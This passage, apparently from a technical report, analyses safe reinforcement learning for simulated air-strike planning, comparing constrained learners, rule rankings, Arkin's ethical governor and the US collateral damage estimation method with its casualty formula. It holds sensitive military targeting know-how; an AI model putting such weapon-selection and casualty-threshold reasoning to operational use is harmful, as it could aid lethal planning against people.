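If the 5% limit applies to the average over both situations, the cautious plan is best in both. It earns 0.80 and violates in exactly 5% of missions, but all of those missions are in B, where crews face twice the stated risk. If the limit applies to each situation separately, the planner has to stand down in B, and the average reward falls to (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55. A planner that may choose at random can raise the average reward to 0.675 by using the cautious plan in half of the B missions and standing down in the rest, which keeps the violation rate in B at 5%.

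Most research limits the average cost over a mission. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to state a limit, the strictest of which must hold with certainty at every step. They explain that the average is popular because costs add up over a mission exactly as rewards do, so an algorithm built for one can handle the other. It is much harder to train directly for a limit on the chance that anything goes wrong during a long mission. Designers can instead limit the average number of violations, which is stricter because the chance of at least one violation never exceeds that average.

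CONCORD avoids that difficulty because it makes only one decision per mission, and that decision either violates a limit or doesn't. There is still a choice between limiting the average across scenarios and setting a separate limit for each one.

### A penalty that changes during training

For the average limit, the task is to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below 0.05. The standard method turns this into a single score:

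score = average reward − λ × (average cost − 0.05)

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier that acts as a penalty for violations. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which released a set of test problems for such methods, compares it to a fine for collisions, charged to a self-driving car that earns money per trip. Designers usually set this fine before training. With a constraint, they set an acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

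In the two-situation example, when λ is 0, the agent uses the risky plan in both situations and commits violations in 60% of missions, so the algorithm raises λ. Once λ passes 0.33, the agent becomes cautious in A but stays risky in B, and the average violation rate falls to 30%. Once λ passes 0.4, the agent is cautious in both, the average is exactly 5%, and λ stops rising.

Any fixed penalty between 0.4 and 5 would have led to the same behaviour. A fixed penalty above 5 would have made the agent stand down in B, which also satisfies the stricter limit. But a designer could not have derived that threshold of 5 from the 5% limit. It equals the 0.5 points of reward lost by standing down, divided by the cautious plan's 10% violation rate, and a designer knows neither figure before training. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue for constraints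 partly because a designer cannot work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety without running the learning algorithm.

According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), adjusting the penalty during training is guaranteed to reach the best policy only with unlimited data. With limited data, the multiplier that sets the penalty reacts late, and the agent can swing between taking too much risk and being too cautious. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this instability as widely recognised.

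On some problems the multiplier never settles. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time watching each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. The best policy is to flip a coin at every step, but no fixed set of weights can ensure that the agent learns it. If λ keeps changing while the agent operates, the agent moves back and forth between the regions and meets both requirements in the long run. If engineers stop the process and keep the latest policy, that policy may fail a requirement.

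Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore let the multipliers keep changing after training. This suits a patrol that lasts for weeks. For separate air strikes, it would mean offsetting a dangerous mission with safer ones later, which would not protect the crew on the dangerous mission.

### A screen for risky plans

Bagci and colleagues designed a learner, HardNet-PPO, to meet the limit in every scenario. It can choose only from what they call a certified set of plans. Five neural networks, trained on the missions flown so far, each predict how likely a plan is to cause a violation. A plan enters the set only if the highest of the five predictions is 5% or less. The set always includes the option to stand down.

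The program enforces the set with a method from *HardNet* (2024), which builds limits into a neural network so that its output always respects them. It gives every plan outside the set a probability of zero. This guarantees that the program will choose a plan from the set, but not that the mission will stay within the limits. The five networks can misjudge a plan, and even a plan that belongs in the set, with a true risk of 4%, will sometimes violate a limit. Bagci and colleagues say that "certified" refers to a learned screen, not a formal guarantee.

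A learner that flew only approved plans would never test whether other plans were safe. HardNet-PPO may therefore try plans outside the approved set during the first 6,000 of its 8,000 training missions, but only while violations in the scenario stay below about 5% of the missions flown. After each violation, it flies only approved plans in that scenario for roughly 20 missions.

In the last 2,000 missions, the learner stops exploring and compares the screen's predictions with the mission results. In one run, 21 of 400 missions attacking an air base violated a limit, slightly more than 5%, although the screen had passed every plan. The program then lowered the highest predicted chance of a violation it would accept in that scenario from 5% to 1.3%. In later tests, the recommended plan violated a limit in 5 of 200 missions.

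### Why a 5% limit takes 59 clean trials

If a plan's true violation rate is 5%, its chance of completing n independent missions without a violation is 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 missions and 4.8% for 59. A plan with a higher violation rate has an even lower chance. A tester therefore needs 59 missions without a violation to say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%.

One violation raises the required number of missions to 93, and two raise it to 124. Nuclear engineers use the same numbers. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) describe 59 runs of a simulation code as a common standard in that industry. In drug safety the usual shortcut is the "rule of 3", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If none of n patients suffers a given side effect, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/n. This gives 5.1% for 59 patients and 1.5% for 200.

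Bagci and colleagues tested each trained policy on 200 new missions per scenario and calculated the upper limit on its true violation rate with an exact formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound. With 4 violations, the bound is 4.5%, so the policy passes. With 5 to 10 violations, the observed rate is within 5% but the bound is above it, so the policy fails. It takes at least 16 violations to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 5%. A policy with a true rate of 3 or 4% will usually fail, so failing doesn't prove that a policy is unsafe.

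Testers have to collect these trials separately for each scenario. Sixty clean missions spread evenly over five scenarios support a 5% limit on the average rate, but the 12 missions in any one scenario only show that the rate for that scenario is below about 22%.

The calculation also assumes that the missions are independent and come from the same distribution, a condition that *CORE-RL* (2026) states for tests of this kind. A simulator meets this condition by drawing new enemy positions for each mission, but it would fail in a real campaign if the enemy moved its missiles after the first raid.

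### How seven learners performed

The five scenarios use real terrain, fictional sides and entries from the simulator's public weapons database. Target and defence positions vary between missions. Each learner trained three times from different random starting points, called seeds, with 8,000 missions each time. Testing used 1,000 new missions per trained policy, or 3,000 per learner.

Bagci and colleagues ran these tests in two ways. In the first, they flew the plan that the policy assigned the highest probability, the one a planning tool would recommend. In the second, they drew a plan at random according to the policy's probabilities, as a tool would if it offered alternatives.

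| Learner | How it handles the limit | Reward | Attack not carried through | Violations, recommended plans | Violations, sampled plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 0.686 | 0% | 1,325 | 1,286 |
| PPO-Lag | Learned penalty | 0.581 | 27% | 12 | 174 |
| PPO-Lag+M | Learned penalty, strike routes through closed airspace removed | 0.570 | 20% | 203 | 237 |
| FOCOPS | Small updates, with a learned penalty | 0.500 | 47% | 12 | 87 |
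| CPO | Small updates, each meant to respect the average limit | 0.497 | 55% | 50 | 153 |
| ASCPO | Limits a pessimistic estimate of the cost | 0.349 | 95% | 25 | 540 |
| HardNet-PPO | Certified set | 0.574 | 26% | 16 | 19 |

The reward and the share of attacks not carried through are for recommended plans, and each violation count is out of 3,000 missions. ASCPO barely learned anything. Bagci and colleagues attribute this to how they adapted it to a single decision, but they did not find the exact cause.

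The unconstrained learner broke a limit in 44% of its missions. In 1,000 of the 1,325 violations, an aircraft entered closed airspace, and in the other 325, a crewed aircraft was lost. All the learners stayed within the fuel limit in nearly every mission.

CPO's results show how an average can hide a dangerous scenario. The method, from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), tries to stay within the average limit at every update. One of its three trained policies had violations in 3.4% of its 1,000 test missions, comfortably within the limit. All 34 violations happened in the attack on the air base, where the rate was 17%. The policy did not attack in three of the other four scenarios, so those 600 missions had little chance of a violation. In the two scenarios where it did attack, the rate was 8.5% (34 of 400 missions). One PPO-Lag+M policy had similar results, with violations in 3.9%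 of missions overall and 19.5% in its worst scenario.

The recommended plan can also be much safer than the alternatives. PPO-Lag violated the limits in 12 missions with recommended plans and in 174 with sampled ones. In one scenario, switching to sampled plans raised one of its policies from no violations in 200 missions to 63. An officer who rejected that policy's first suggestion and asked for another would have taken on a far higher risk without any warning. HardNet-PPO's violations rose only from 16 to 19, because its screen applies to every plan it can produce.

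HardNet-PPO was the only learner whose observed rate stayed at or below 5% in every scenario, for every seed and in both kinds of test. Its statistical bound was also at or below 5% in 27 of the 30 tests. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so one or two of the 30 could be wrong. PPO-Lag and FOCOPS did just as well on recommended plans alone. Three training runs per learner are too few to rank the leaders by reward.

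The experiment also doesn't show how much of HardNet-PPO's advantage on sampled plans came from limiting each scenario and how much came from screening individual plans. The learners with a learned penalty used one multiplier for the average of all five scenarios. Bagci and colleagues could have given each scenario its own multiplier, which would have aimed at the same limit as the certified set. The 2026 work on multiplier networks goes further by training a network to set a separate penalty for every situation.

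All of these tests used new layouts of the five training scenarios. The policies hardly adapted to the layout. In 72 of 105 tests with recommended plans, the policy returned the same plan for all 200 missions. For a sixth kind of strike, the staff would have no test results, and HardNet-PPO would have no adjusted threshold until someone ran enough simulated missions to set one.

### A fixed penalty might have worked for airspace

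The gap between 1,325 violations and 16 is weaker evidence for separate limits over a single weighted score than it appears, because most of the 1,325 were airspace entries and the unconstrained learner's score had no term for airspace. That learner had no reason to avoid closed airspace, just as the AlphaDogfight agents had no reason to keep 500 feet apart.

| Scenario and target | PPO: violations in 600 missions | PPO: reward | HardNet-PPO: violations in 600 missions | HardNet-PPO: reward |
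|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Pan: shelters at an air base | 86 | 0.663 | 10 | 0.679 |
| Basin Ridge: a long-range missile battalion | 192 | 0.651 | 0 | 0.463 |
| Narrow Sea: a coastal command bunker | 400 | 0.705 | 0 | 0.347 |
| North Fell: bunkers near a closed border | 600 | 0.700 | 1 | 0.665 |
| Long Reach: a buried ammunition store | 47 | 0.709 | 5 | 0.716 |

All of PPO's violations in Narrow Sea and North Fell were airspace entries. Routes through closed airspace scored only slightly higher than open routes. In North Fell, PPO's policies scored between 0.692 and 0.704 by crossing the border, while HardNet-PPO's scored between 0.658 and 0.669 without crossing it. In Narrow Sea, the best closed route scored 0.711 and an open one scored 0.693. A fixed penalty of 0.05 for entering closed airspace would have made the open routes score higher in both scenarios.

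In the other three scenarios, the reward did not favour the dangerous plans. In Basin Ridge, one PPO policy lost aircraft in 192 of 200 missions and scored 0.539, while the other two found a plan that lost none and scored about 0.71. The first policy never found that safer plan. A heavier penalty for lost aircraft might have led it to try other plans or to stand down.

Bagci and colleagues did not run the unconstrained learner with a penalty for violations, so their results cannot show whether a well-tuned penalty would have matched the constrained learners. Testing seven penalty sizes with three seeds each would take 21 training runs, as many as the whole study used. At 2.5 to 9 hours of simulator time per run, the test would take between two and eight days.

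Even a penalty that worked would not set the same limit for every plan, because it would tolerate more risk from plans that earn more. Suppose each violation deducts λ points. A plan that earns 0.70 before penalties then beats standing down, which earns 0.34, if it commits violations in less than 0.36/λ of its missions. With λ at 7.2, the cut-off is 5%, as intended. For a plan that earns only 0.50, the same penalty puts the cut-off at 0.16/7.2, or 2.2%. Some commanders may want to accept more risk when a plan earns more, but that is a different instruction from "at most 5%".

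Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general argument that a constraint sets a level anyone can check, whereas a penalty sets a trade-off. Lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning, but everyone can see a stated limit change from 5% to 10%. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed penalties they tried, spanning six orders of magnitude, hit the target. A learned multiplier hit it with 15 of 20 settings for how fast the multiplier changes. They concede that a finer search might well find a penalty that works, and that fixed penalties are often good enough when a requirement is negotiable.

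Ramirez and colleagues also suggest watching the multiplier, because one that never stops growing often means the agent cannot satisfy the constraint. In CONCORD the multiplier was still rising at the end of every PPO-Lag and PPO-Lag+M run. The agent could always satisfy the constraint by standing down, so 8,000 missions were probably too few. Half of the 12 runs that aimed at the average limit, leaving out ASCPO's, were still above 5% when training ended.

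### Standing down where a good plan existed

HardNet-PPO scored 0.112 lower than the unconstrained learner, and about 0.109 of that gap came from Basin Ridge and Narrow Sea. In the ten cases where its recommended plan did real damage to the target, it averaged 0.690, against 0.692 for the unconstrained learner in the same cases. The safety limits barely lowered its score when it found a safe way to attack, but in Basin Ridge and Narrow Sea it mostly didn't find one.

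Good plans existed in both Basin Ridge and Narrow Sea. In Basin Ridge, four F-16s could fly low along the leftmost route and release glide bombs without first attacking the defences. Two of the three unconstrained policies recommended this plan, which violated no limits in 400 test missions. In Narrow Sea, one unconstrained policy found a plan that destroyed 87% of the target value without a violation in 200 missions. Five of the constrained learners, excluding ASCPO, produced 30 recommendations for these two scenarios. Only three were both safe and effective, and in 23 cases the recommendation was not to attack.

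The training records show that HardNet-PPO did poorly because each violation stopped it from exploring for about 20 missions. The unconstrained learner found its safe plans only after a period in which about two thirds of its missions in the scenario broke a limit, and HardNet-PPO could not go through such a period. In Basin Ridge, one of its policies attacked in 58 of the 1,200 missions open to exploration, and 55 of those attacks broke a limit. After that, it had no prospect of completing 59 trials of any plan without a violation. A policy trained from another seed happened to try the low route early enough and learned to use it.

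HardNet-PPO had about 325 violations per training run, compared with 2,760 to 4,332 for the unconstrained learner, but the trials took place in a simulator, so the reduction protected nobody. Ray and colleagues remark that dangerous exploration in a simulator is "usually not concerning". Strict limits on violations during training would make sense if real crews were at risk, but a planner that trains only in simulation could be allowed any number of them and held to the 5% limit only in the final tests.

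More simulation would also help. Flying each of the 6,336 plans other than the stand-down plans 59 times would take about 374,000 missions per scenario, or roughly 15 days on one copy of the simulator at 3.5 seconds a mission. The search could finish much sooner by dropping most bad plans after a few violations. The remaining plans would then need a second round of tests, because some bad plans pass the first by luck. If 1,000 plans had a true violation rate of 5%, about 48 would complete 59 missions without a violation.

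A recommendation to stand down can therefore mean that no acceptable plan exists or that the learner has not found one yet. Neither case records a violation. Bagci and colleagues want tools to report how often they recommend standing down and how much damage their plans do, alongside the violation rate. The damage figure matters because a plan can go ahead and still achieve nothing. In Narrow Sea, one HardNet-PPO policy launched cruise missiles in all 200 test missions without losing an aircraft or destroying a target. It scored 0.349, barely more than standing down. The plan that destroyed 87% of the target value differed only in sending a second flight against the defences at the same time.

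Staff who saw only "0 violations in 200 missions" might well have approved the useless plan. The score also has no term for where the missiles landed.

### No limit on civilian harm

Neither CONCORD's reward nor its cost has a term for people near the target. A close-in bomb and a long-range missile might pose very different risks to a neighbourhood, but CONCORD would choose between them by target damage, exposure and losses.

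Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what an agent should do, since someone still has to write the cost function. They reply that a list of things to avoid carries over from one task to the next more easily than a reward does. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. CONCORD supports both the objection and the reply, because its three limits applied unchanged to five very different strikes but left out the same people in all five.

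A designer could add a fourth condition to the cost, such as a cap on expected civilian casualties like the one that selected plan B in the three-plan example. Militaries have set numerical limits of that kind. But the cost is either 0 or 1, so a mission just over the cap would receive the same cost as one that killed hundreds. Reducing harm further below the cap would not lower the cost, although Article 57 requires attackers to minimise civilian harm. The designer would also need a term for civilian harm in the reward, or a rule that picks the least harmful of several equally effective plans.

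A tolerated 5% rate suits events that partly depend on luck, such as losing an aircraft to a missile, but not a prohibition, because a planner could break a rule in one mission out of twenty and still pass. Where Bagci and colleagues could check a prohibition in advance, they removed the forbidden plans, and none of HardNet-PPO's 6,000 test missions entered closed airspace. A planner could exclude hospitals and other protected sites from its targets in the same way, provided someone had marked them correctly on the map.

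## Ranking rules above the mission

When even rare violations are unacceptable, as with attacks on hospitals, designers can rank the rule against them above the mission, so that no amount of success makes up for breaking it. An early military prototype did this with a fixed series of checks. Newer methods train the agent itself to follow a ranking, but they have difficulty when every useful action carries some risk of breaking the top rule.

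### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated an "ethical governor" for a simulated armed drone, with funding from the US Army Research Office. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes attacks and the hardware that would carry them out. It does not learn, and it can only block or change the proposed attacks.

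Each rule in its database has an origin, a plain description, an on/off switch and a logical condition. The rule protecting cultural property, for example, applies when the drone has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Rules from the law of war carry over from mission to mission, and changing them requires two-key permission. Rules of engagement apply only to the current mission.

A proposed attack has to pass four checks:

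1. The drone has identified the target with at least the certainty that planners chose for the mission.
2. No prohibition applies.
3. At least one rule requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.
4. The expected harm is acceptable given the target's importance.

If any check fails, the drone holds fire. For the fourth check, the governor uses a table with five levels of importance, ranging from one that justifies no collateral damage to one that justifies a lot of it. Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the release position that does the least harm without breaking a prohibition. If the harm is still too high, it tries a less effective weapon.

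The team described two simulated scenarios in detail. In one, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the other, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

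The second result shows a weakness in the search, which stops at the first weapon that passes. In the team's hypothetical figures, the bomb endangers civilians within 2,000 feet and has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, while a Hellfire missile endangers them within 20 feet and has a 20% chance. Article 57 requires attackers to choose weapons with a view to minimising civilian harm, but the governor never evaluated whether firing several of the drone's four Hellfires would be better. Both scenarios also assume that the drone has identified its target correctly.

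### Training an agent to follow a ranking

The governor leaves the software beneath it unchanged, so that software can go on proposing forbidden attacks. With strict ranking, the agent learns the order of priorities during training. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a process of elimination. Let Π₀ be the set of all policies and Vᵢ the expected return on objective i. Then

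Πᵢ = the policies in Πᵢ₋₁ with the highest Vᵢ

The first round keeps only the policies that do best on the first objective. The second round keeps only the remaining policies that do best on the second objective, and so on. The agent may use any policy that is left after the last round.

Learned estimates almost never tie exactly, so a tiny error in the estimates for the first objective could settle the choice before the second is considered. Skalse and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, τ. In each situation, the learner predicts the future reward of every action on every objective. It discards the actions that fall more than τ below the best on the first objective, then repeats this with the second objective among the actions that remain.

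They prove that this method learns the true ranking under certain conditions, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and that τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. They concede that designers generally cannot know this gap in advance. For any larger τ, they prove only that the loss on each of the top two objectives is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, that limit is 100 times τ, so an agent allowed to add 0.001 expected breaches at each decision could add as many as 0.1 over a long mission.

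A tolerance can be absolute or relative to the best achievable result. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller who accepts arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time, rather than setting a fixed deadline. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose a relative tolerance for a simulated car that ranks safety above traffic rules and comfort. They warn that applying a fixed threshold at each step can produce arbitrarily bad policies even when a good one exists. For civilian harm, the two often coincide. If standing down harms nobody, "at most one percentage point riskier than the safest plan" means the same as "a risk of at most 1%".

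Unlike a constraint, a ranking does not require designers to know how much safety is achievable. But Skalse and colleagues found that a ranked agent may pursue the mission after failing to learn the rule. In a simulated road junction with dense traffic, agents trained with any of the tested methods collided about as often as one acting at random, yet the ranked agents still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but it would be dangerous in an armed agent, which would keep learning to hit its targets even if it could not learn to spare civilians.

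### Restraining bolts

In a small problem, a large enough penalty can also produce the same behaviour as a ranking, if someone can work out how large it must be. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, IJCAI 2025) calculates the size needed for its method, ordered normative restraining bolts. Its tests did not involve military tasks.

The method has five steps:

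1. The designer describes each rule by the events that would break it, using a formal logic that can express the order of events.
2. A program turns each description into a small state machine that tracks events and registers breaches. A rule such as "visit the market before sunset" needs this memory, because the agent's position at sunset doesn't show where it has been.
3. Each rule becomes a separate objective that loses one point per breach, and the mission ranks last.
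4. An algorithm finds the policies that are best under some set of weights, picks the one that follows the ranking, and computes the smallest weights that make it score highest.
5. The agent learns to maximise the weighted sum.

An earlier version of the restraining bolt rewarded agents for obeying rules. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, explains why that can fail. A car obeys "stop if pedestrians are at the crossing" whenever there are no pedestrians. If it earns points for obeying, it can collect them by driving around without ever reaching its destination.

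Neufeld and colleagues tested their method on a merchant who gathers wood and ore on a grid and sells them at a market. Bandits attack the merchant in certain areas.

| Test | Rules | Weights | What the merchant did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | First, reach the market before sunset; second, stay out of dangerous areas | 15.5 and 57.5 | Crossed one dangerous area to reach the market and avoided another, although it led to more goods |
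| Duty after a breach | Stay out of dangerous areas; if attacked in one, give up the goods | 2.9 and 67.7 | Gave up its goods in the first area and avoided the second |
| Exception | Do not cut wood; after 15 steps, cutting is allowed while carrying none | 88.1 and −88.1 | Passed the first tree, cut wood at the second, then stopped cutting |

The exception is a reward that exactly cancels the penalty. Users can also suspend a rule after training by setting its weight to zero, although the program may then have to recalculate the other weights. The option to suspend rules would suit rules of engagement, which can change between missions.

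A simple limit only separates keeping a rule from breaking it, so it is hard to use one to express what an agent must do after a breach. A military example might be an order to leave closed airspace by the shortest route after entering it by mistake. The researchers had to push the merchant towards the market, because otherwise it could get stuck near home and never face the bandits.

In the conflict test, the first-ranked rule has a weight of 15.5 and the second-ranked rule has a weight of 57.5. This is probably because the merchant also earns points for selling at the market, so a smaller penalty is enough to enforce the first rule. An inspector who saw only the weights would guess the ranking backwards. The written ranking is therefore much easier to check than the reward it produces.

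Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under the computed weights minimises breaches of the top rule, then breaches of the second among the policies that remain, and so on. The guarantee assumes that the agent learns an optimal policy and that the program always labels events correctly, for example by recognising every dangerous area. It applies to a discounted count of breaches, in which later breaches count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, two breaches ten steps from now count as about 0.7 of a breach today, so the agent would choose them over one immediate breach. Few people would accept that choice if the breaches were civilian deaths.

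The calculation also took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory for the two rules in the conflict test, and the computing resources it needs can grow exponentially with the number of situations the agent might face.

### When every useful option carries some risk

When the merchant's only rule was a ban on entering dangerous areas, it circled near home until time ran out, because every route to the market crossed one. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes the same problem with a self-driving car, which never leaves a perfectly safe garage if avoiding collisions ranks first.

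An armed agent that ranks "minimise the chance of harming a civilian" above its mission would never attack if standing down carried no risk to civilians. It would not bomb an isolated radar station in the desert, however valuable, if doing so carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing a passing herder. CONCORD often stood down because it had not found a good plan, but this agent would do so even if it knew every plan perfectly.

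If standing down also endangers civilians, perhaps because the radar guides missiles towards a city, the agent may attack. But it will choose the option safest for civilians, and the mission will matter only if two options are exactly equally safe.

Skalse and colleagues saw something similar in a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent sometimes moved in a random direction. One of their ranked learners was the safest of all the methods but never earned any reward. Two others were less safe, but earned more than the constrained learners they were compared with. Approximate ranking therefore does not always stop an agent from earning reward, though it may be hard to predict which version will.

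An infinite penalty for killing a civilian would not help an agent choose between actions that all carry some risk of doing so. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith gives the example of a doctor choosing between three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million chance of killing the patient. If a death counts as infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, so the calculation gives no reason to choose the safest. If the doctor ranked the drugs by comparing these probabilities directly, the third would at least come first.

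*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three ways to apply an absolute priority when outcomes are uncertain. The priority could forbid any action with the slightest risk of a breach, but that would rule out almost everything. It could apply only when a breach is certain, which is almost never the case. The third option is a threshold, such as a 1% risk of killing a civilian, which again requires someone to choose a number.

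Huemer adds that a threshold leads to inconsistent verdicts. Suppose two strikes each carry an independent 0.8% risk of killing a civilian. Each is below the 1% threshold, but the chance that at least one of them kills a civilian is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%, so the rule permits each strike but forbids the pair. A commander could avoid the inconsistency by applying the threshold only to single strikes, but would then be accepting a 55% chance of killing at least one civilian over a hundred such strikes.

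Smith thinks that priorities can still hold if people may ignore sufficiently small risks, an idea he takes from Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020). Smith would judge whether a risk is small enough by how abnormal the bad outcome would be, not by how probable it is. This avoids choosing a probability threshold, but simulated missions produce frequencies, so engineers would need another way to measure abnormality.

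### Weakening the ranking

Neufeld and colleagues solve the garage problem by letting a large improvement on a lower rule outweigh a slight loss on a higher one. With two ranked rules, they compare policies by

score = M + b·L + b²·H

M is the mission reward as a share of the maximum. L and H are the shares of possible breaches of the lower and higher rules, respectively, that the agent avoids. The larger b is, the closer this comes to a strict ranking.

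Suppose two policies earn the same mission reward. Policy A avoids 99.9% of possible breaches of the higher rule and 50% of possible breaches of the lower one, while policy B avoids 99.5% and 95%. With b at 10, the value used in the experiments, the rules add 104.9 to A's score and 109 to B's. A scores higher only if b is above 112.5. Whether B's extra breaches of the higher rule are acceptable is a moral question, but here the answer depends on b, a setting that most commanders would find hard to interpret.

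They tested this approach on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player normally gains points by eating ghosts. With one learning algorithm, a ban on eating ghosts lowered the average score from 1,498 to 839 and the average number eaten from 3.6 per game to 0.005, or about one every 200 games. That is good compliance for a neural network, but the ban was not absolute.

A second test ranked the ban on eating ghosts below a duty to eat one before reaching 100 points. With the same penalties, one algorithm broke the duty in 4% of games and another broke it in 41%. The second algorithm ate a ghost in fewer than 10% of games, so it mostly followed the ban instead. A tester therefore has to check the trained agent as well as the ranking and the penalties.

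The earlier guarantee does not apply to Pac-Man because the game is too large for the exact calculation. To find penalties, the researchers tried 100 combinations and trained five policies for each. For the rule sets that needed the longest training, this comes to about 2,500 hours on a single processor core.

### Bans on choosing a target

Some rules can take absolute priority without preventing the agent from acting, because it can act and still be certain of following them. The most important candidate is the ban on attacking civilians, which forbids making them the target. Harm to the herder near the radar station would be incidental, so that risk falls under the rules on proportionality and precautions.

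Huemer discusses this reply using the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm differently from harm that people foresee but do not intend. A pilot may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians, but may well know that killing them is not the aim. An absolute ban on intentional killing therefore leaves the pilot free to attack a military target. For a learning agent, engineers would have to apply the ban to something they can observe, such as the target the agent selects. A ban applied that way would not catch an agent that had learned to select trucks beside crowds because hitting the crowds raised its score.

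Huemer's more serious objection is that people can be unsure whom they are harming. If an agent is 98% confident that a figure is a soldier, an absolute ban does not settle whether it may fire. Requiring complete certainty would again keep the agent from acting, and requiring anything less means setting a threshold. The first check in Arkin's governor used one. The treaty's rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt covers cases below the threshold but does not specify how much doubt is enough.

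Absolute bans work best when applying them requires no guesswork. Once a program has removed protected sites from the possible targets, for example, the agent can't select one, however large the reward.

### Learned habits instead of rules

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, criticise both fixed rules and single rewards. They argue that rules require someone to write down the right principles in advance and break down in ambiguous or new situations. They also argue that a single reward hides trade-offs between values and encourages agents to exploit the score. They propose training agents to have stable habits, such as honesty or fairness, partly by having them learn from imperfect examples set by people or other agents.

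Ghasemi and Crowley's paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its proposed design keeps some rules, using a hard filter to enforce non-negotiable limits before another component chooses between a policy based on virtues and one based on outcomes. They leave open whether training would still reduce the virtues to a single reward.

Their most useful suggestion for a military tester is to change an agent's incentives and see whether its good behaviour lasts. The merchant might fail this test. Its penalty for entering dangerous areas was close to the smallest that would work with the original rewards. If the goods beyond the second area became much more valuable, a merchant retrained with the same penalty could learn to collect them. The ranking would still put the ban above profit, but the penalty would not enforce it until someone recalculated the weights.

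## Setting acceptable civilian harm in advance

Banning certain targets does not determine how much incidental harm an attack on a lawful target may cause. The US military used numerical thresholds for this harm for well over a decade. After 2001, its rules of engagement often stated how many civilian casualties a strike could be expected to cause before the officer in charge had to ask a superior. A designer could copy such a number into an agent as a constraint, but it would not serve the same purpose.

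### How US forces estimate civilian casualties

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the US method step by step. A classified version has since replaced it. The method comes down to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or environmental hazards within the weapon's reach?
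3. Could another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is that harm excessive for the military advantage, and does the decision have to go to a higher commander?

Analysts answer the second and third questions with tables that list each weapon's collateral effects radius, the distance within which the risk to people or buildings is unacceptable. If nothing civilian lies within that distance of the target, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, the analyst moves to the next of five levels.

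| Level | What the analyst considers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon | Under 10% chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing in the open |
| 2 | Guided weapons in general | Same |
| 3 | A particular weapon and fuse | Same |
| 4 | The construction of nearby buildings | Under 1% chance of structural damage from the blast |
| 5 | The number of casualties | A cutoff value from the rules of engagement |

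Each level adds restrictions. For example, a bomb may have to explode underground or inside the target, which contains its fragments but may weaken its effect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the method as balancing risk to the mission, risk to friendly forces and risk of collateral damage, and acknowledge that reducing the last can increase the other two.

At level 5, the analyst calculates the casualties for each building or outdoor area:

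casualties = (affected area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The population figures come from regional tables, which give separate values for day, night and special events. A building's casualty factor is 1 if any part of it lies in the inner zone of the radius and 0.25 if only the outer zone reaches it.

A three-storey apartment block measuring 60 by 50 feet has 9,000 square feet of floor. If half of the block is within the outer zone, 4,500 square feet are affected. With 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day, 6 by night, and a casualty factor of 0.25, the estimate is 4.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 2.25 casualties by day and 4.5 × 6 × 0.25 = 6.75 by night, which the analyst rounds up to 3 and 7. With a cutoff of 5, the target counts as low risk on the condition "day attack only". If one corner of the block reached into the inner zone, the casualty factor would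 rise to 1 and the estimates to 9 and 27.

The method leaves out unpredictable passing cars and pedestrians, weapon malfunctions, and secondary explosions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts never to present the result as a precise casualty count. They also note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, which a casualty formula cannot correct.

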